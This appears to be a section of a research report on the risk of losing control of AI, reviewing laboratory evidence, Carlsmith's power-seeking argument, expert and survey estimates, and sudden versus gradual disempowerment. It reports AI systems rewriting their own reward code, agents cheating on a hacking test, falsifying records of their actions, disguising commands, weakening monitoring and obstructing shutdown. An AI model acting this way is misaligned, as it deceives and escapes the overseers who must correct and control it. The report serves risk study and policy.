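Under strict loss of control, people cannot regain control, so a faster investigation or a larger staff would come too late. Any precautions that could help must be in place beforehand, such as limits on what systems are allowed to do, proof that shutdown works, and a willingness to delay a model that nobody yet knows how to contain. Most measures that would require every developer to take these precautions are still drafts.

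## Evidence reviews and expert judgement on catastrophic outcomes

People regained control after every AI incident that became public in 2026. No combination of technical failures with competition, distrust and weak institutions has ever caused a permanent loss of control, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of one from past cases. Researchers instead study whether AI systems have the abilities and tendencies that such a disaster would require, and experts judge how companies and governments would behave.

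### How strong the laboratory evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of AI systems that can act on their own. They identified eight relevant properties from published accounts of how such a system might escape control. They selected influential studies from existing surveys and online searches up to August 2025 instead of trying to find every study, and acknowledge that this probably favoured striking positive results.

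Three authors separately graded each study for each property it examined. They asked whether the test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority view counted. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Mostly "proceed with caution" grades made a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the evidence pointed, and at least two "reasonable" grades changed "weakly" to "highly". The authors then combined the studies of each property.

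| Property | Studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that happened to work in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative, because the studies conflict |
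| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it faces a test) | 6 | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues therefore call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study earned a "reasonable" grade for whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. In one reward-hacking study, for example, Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own rewards, without being trained to. They did so less than 1 percent of the time, and further training did not eliminate the behavior. However, a developer might never train a model on such a sequence of tasks.

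The verdicts depend a good deal on who does the grading. Nearly 79 percent of individual grades were "proceed with caution", so the scale did little to separate strong studies from weak ones. Uuk and colleagues estimate that a stricter grader would leave only strategic deception as weakly plausible, while a more generous one might raise agency and strategic deception to highly plausible.

The review appeared in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the 2026 incidents. Those incidents would be most relevant to reward hacking, because the main doubt was whether it would occur without an experiment designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's agents cheated on a test of hacking skill without anyone asking them to. The evidence on situational awareness has become more mixed. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now regularly recognise tests,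 but in Anthropic's incidents Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real network for a simulation. Incidents are more realistic than laboratory studies, but their causes are harder to isolate.

Uuk and colleagues also doubt that safeguards will keep pace with capabilities without deliberate intervention, because research on capabilities has far more money, moves faster and meets less institutional resistance than research on safeguards. They did not grade the evidence for this claim the way they graded the studies. The difference in funding alone does not show that safeguards will fall behind, since some, such as disconnecting a test computer, cost little.

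The review excludes cases in which people hand decisions to AI because of competition or misplaced trust and can no longer oversee those decisions. It therefore tests some of the technical steps by which social and technical failures could combine, but not the social steps.

### What loss of control would require

Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require AI systems to have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The relevant features of the environment are how critical the systems are that the AI works with, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. Competition can affect all of these features, for instance when a company gives an agent broad permissions to match a rival's product. It can also affect propensity if hurried developers train models on tasks that reward cheating.

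Some experts think these conditions could combine to cause human extinction. Others find this implausible, either because they think AI will never be capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The monitoring argument depends partly on institutions using the monitors they have, and in July 2026 OpenAI had working monitors but did not apply them to the tests in question.

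In February, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI agents could not work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept joint projects going for days by leaving each other notes, which already makes that judgement look dated. The agents did not show that they could survive a determined effort to remove them, which is much harder.

War could bring the conditions together. The main hypothesis of *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is that wars other than those between great powers make armed forces and governments more likely to deploy misaligned systems and give them dangerous powers, in conditions where people struggle to detect and contain failures. If a war doubled both the chance of deploying such a system and the expected harm from each deployment, the overall expected harm would be four times as high. These figures are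 only illustrative, but they show how one social cause could act at several points in the same pathway.

### Why someone might deploy a dangerous system

Deployment is central to an older argument by Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* examines why anyone would release a system that might try to take power from humans. It breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

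| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
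| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Someone who now regards the first step as certain but keeps the other original figures would get about 8 percent.

Carlsmith considers deployment at two steps of his argument, first where unsafe systems "look attractive" and again where some of them cause damage after release. He argues that a release can be a sensible gamble for one company even when it is a terrible one for society. Suppose a release earns a company 10 units but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in which the company would lose 1,000 units and everyone else would lose a million. The company's expected loss is 1 unit, so it gains 9 on average, while everyone else loses 1,000 on average.

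Small risks also add up. If 500 companies each independently took a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39 percent. If all 500 systems shared a flaw that made them fail together or not at all, the chance would remain 0.1 percent, but a failure would affect every company at once.

Carlsmith treats recklessness as avoidable. A system that visibly misbehaves is hard to sell, and safety failures can be expensive, with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes costing an estimated $20 billion directly. Drug companies also compete to be first, but regulation and liability help prevent a race to the bottom on safety. The greater danger is a system that is extremely useful and passes its tests, particularly if rivals are already using something similar.

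Warning shots could interrupt the sequence. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. But developers might train away the visible misbehaviour without correcting its cause, and more capable systems might be better at avoiding detection. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, since scientists reached a consensus on it in the 1980s but emissions were still a problem decades later.

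The result is very sensitive to such judgements. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. If better incentives and institutions halved the original probabilities for the two deployment steps, the total would fall from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent.

### What individual experts conclude

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, considers it a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. In August 2026 she wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was describing how far the behaviour had progressed, not giving a takeover a probability above 50 percent. Her reasons included the number of agents involved, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to falsify records of their actions. About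 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained commands disguised as other commands.

Cotra expected that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while staff handed them more and more work. If governments and armed forces also came to depend on these systems, the agents could eventually seize power.

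This is a joint pathway, because the hidden agents gain control only if people keep delegating to them. The suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring described in California's lawsuit against OpenAI give some support to its early steps. The later steps are much more speculative. The July agents were trying to pass a test, not to keep power, and there is no established scale for measuring "halfway". The forecast about hidden operations covers the six months to the end of February 2027, so it is still open.

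Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. Hubinger nevertheless judged current models to be low-risk. The two judgements are consistent if most of the danger comes from future models, in which case the risk also depends on what developers and governments do before those models are built.

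Earlier statements by prominent figures are less specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. It also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent.

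### What surveys ask about social causes

Most surveys cover AI as a whole, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about 24 separate risks, including competition, governance failure and misalignment. They ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own.

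The 272 participants came from 37 countries, though 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Others volunteered or came through professional networks.

Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave one set of answers assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and another assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

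The survey described "competitive dynamics" as a race among developers or states, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", which is close to a definition of a joint pathway. On average, experts gave competitive dynamics a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm without new safeguards, about the same as misalignment, and gave governance failure about 14 percent. With pragmatic efforts, the estimates fell to 7 percent for competition and 9 percent for misalignment.

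The expert ratings do not show that competition is the easier problem. The more hopeful scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort, which competition may prevent. Different groups of experts judged competition and misalignment, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. The categories also overlap. A misaligned model released in a race could count under either, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

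### Why the figures are hard to compare

AI researchers as a group give lower estimates than many of the best-known individuals. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5 percent, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. In a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

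| Who | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament forecasters | Extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Above 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Amodei | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
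| Saeri and colleagues, on misalignment | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | By 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with new safeguards |

The outcomes differ enormously in size. Carlsmith cites a figure of about $160 billion in 2021 dollars for the cost of Hurricane Katrina. An AI failure that costly would count as "catastrophic" in the Delphi study, so the study's 17 percent figure is not comparable to an estimate of human extinction.

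Respondents also differ in how worried they were to begin with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent in answer to a slightly altered version of the researchers' question. People who attend such events are likely to be more worried than most. Expert panels can have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually concerned, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

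Averaging over more respondents does not remove a shared bias. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median estimate of 10 percent. Nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than human experts' estimates. But many models learn from much the same text, so their estimates are not independent.

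Most estimates also include an unstated assumption about how society will respond. Suppose two experts agree there is a 20 percent chance that someone deploys an extremely dangerous system. If one expects containment to fail one time in 20 and the other expects it to fail half the time, their estimates of catastrophe will be 1 and 10 percent. They disagree only about institutions, but from the published figures they would seem to disagree about AI. Grey and Segerie also list institutional responses among the assumptions that affect such estimates most. Asking separately about dangerous deployment and failed containment, as Carlsmith partly did, would show where experts differ.

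### Sudden and gradual routes

Cotra's scenario ends in a seizure of power, as most older accounts of AI catastrophe do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could instead lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. Each step could follow from ordinary incentives, as when a company replaces workers with cheaper software.

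Saeri and colleagues summarise how AI could dangerously weaken institutions' reasons to look after people. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and voters can remove a government, but those threats lose force if AI can do the work. Better alignment would not necessarily help, because every system could be doing what its owner wanted.

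*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while humans lose power. The criticism is serious for accounts in which institutions decay, because AI development relies on working economies, power grids and supply chains. A severe enough decline might halt AI progress before humans permanently lost control, though the collapse could itself be a disaster.

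The two routes would leave different evidence. The sudden route would be more likely if agents behaved well for months and then exploited a real opportunity, if they repeatedly regained access after staff thought they had removed them, or if capability jumped so rapidly that there was little time to correct mistakes. Reliable detection of hidden agents in realistic exercises would make it less likely.

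The gradual route would look more likely if people kept formal authority but stopped using it, for instance if officials approved nearly every AI recommendation without checking. Lost skills would be another sign. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it. Regular practice without AI might prevent this decline, which is far less severe than humanity losing control.

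An organisation could look for evidence of both the sudden and the gradual route by switching off an important AI system for a week while people did its work. If the system obstructed the shutdown or left hidden copies running, that would suggest the sudden route. If it stopped at once but staff could not manage without it, the gradual route would look more likely. A smooth shutdown would be weaker evidence against the sudden route, because a capable system might recognise the test and cooperate.
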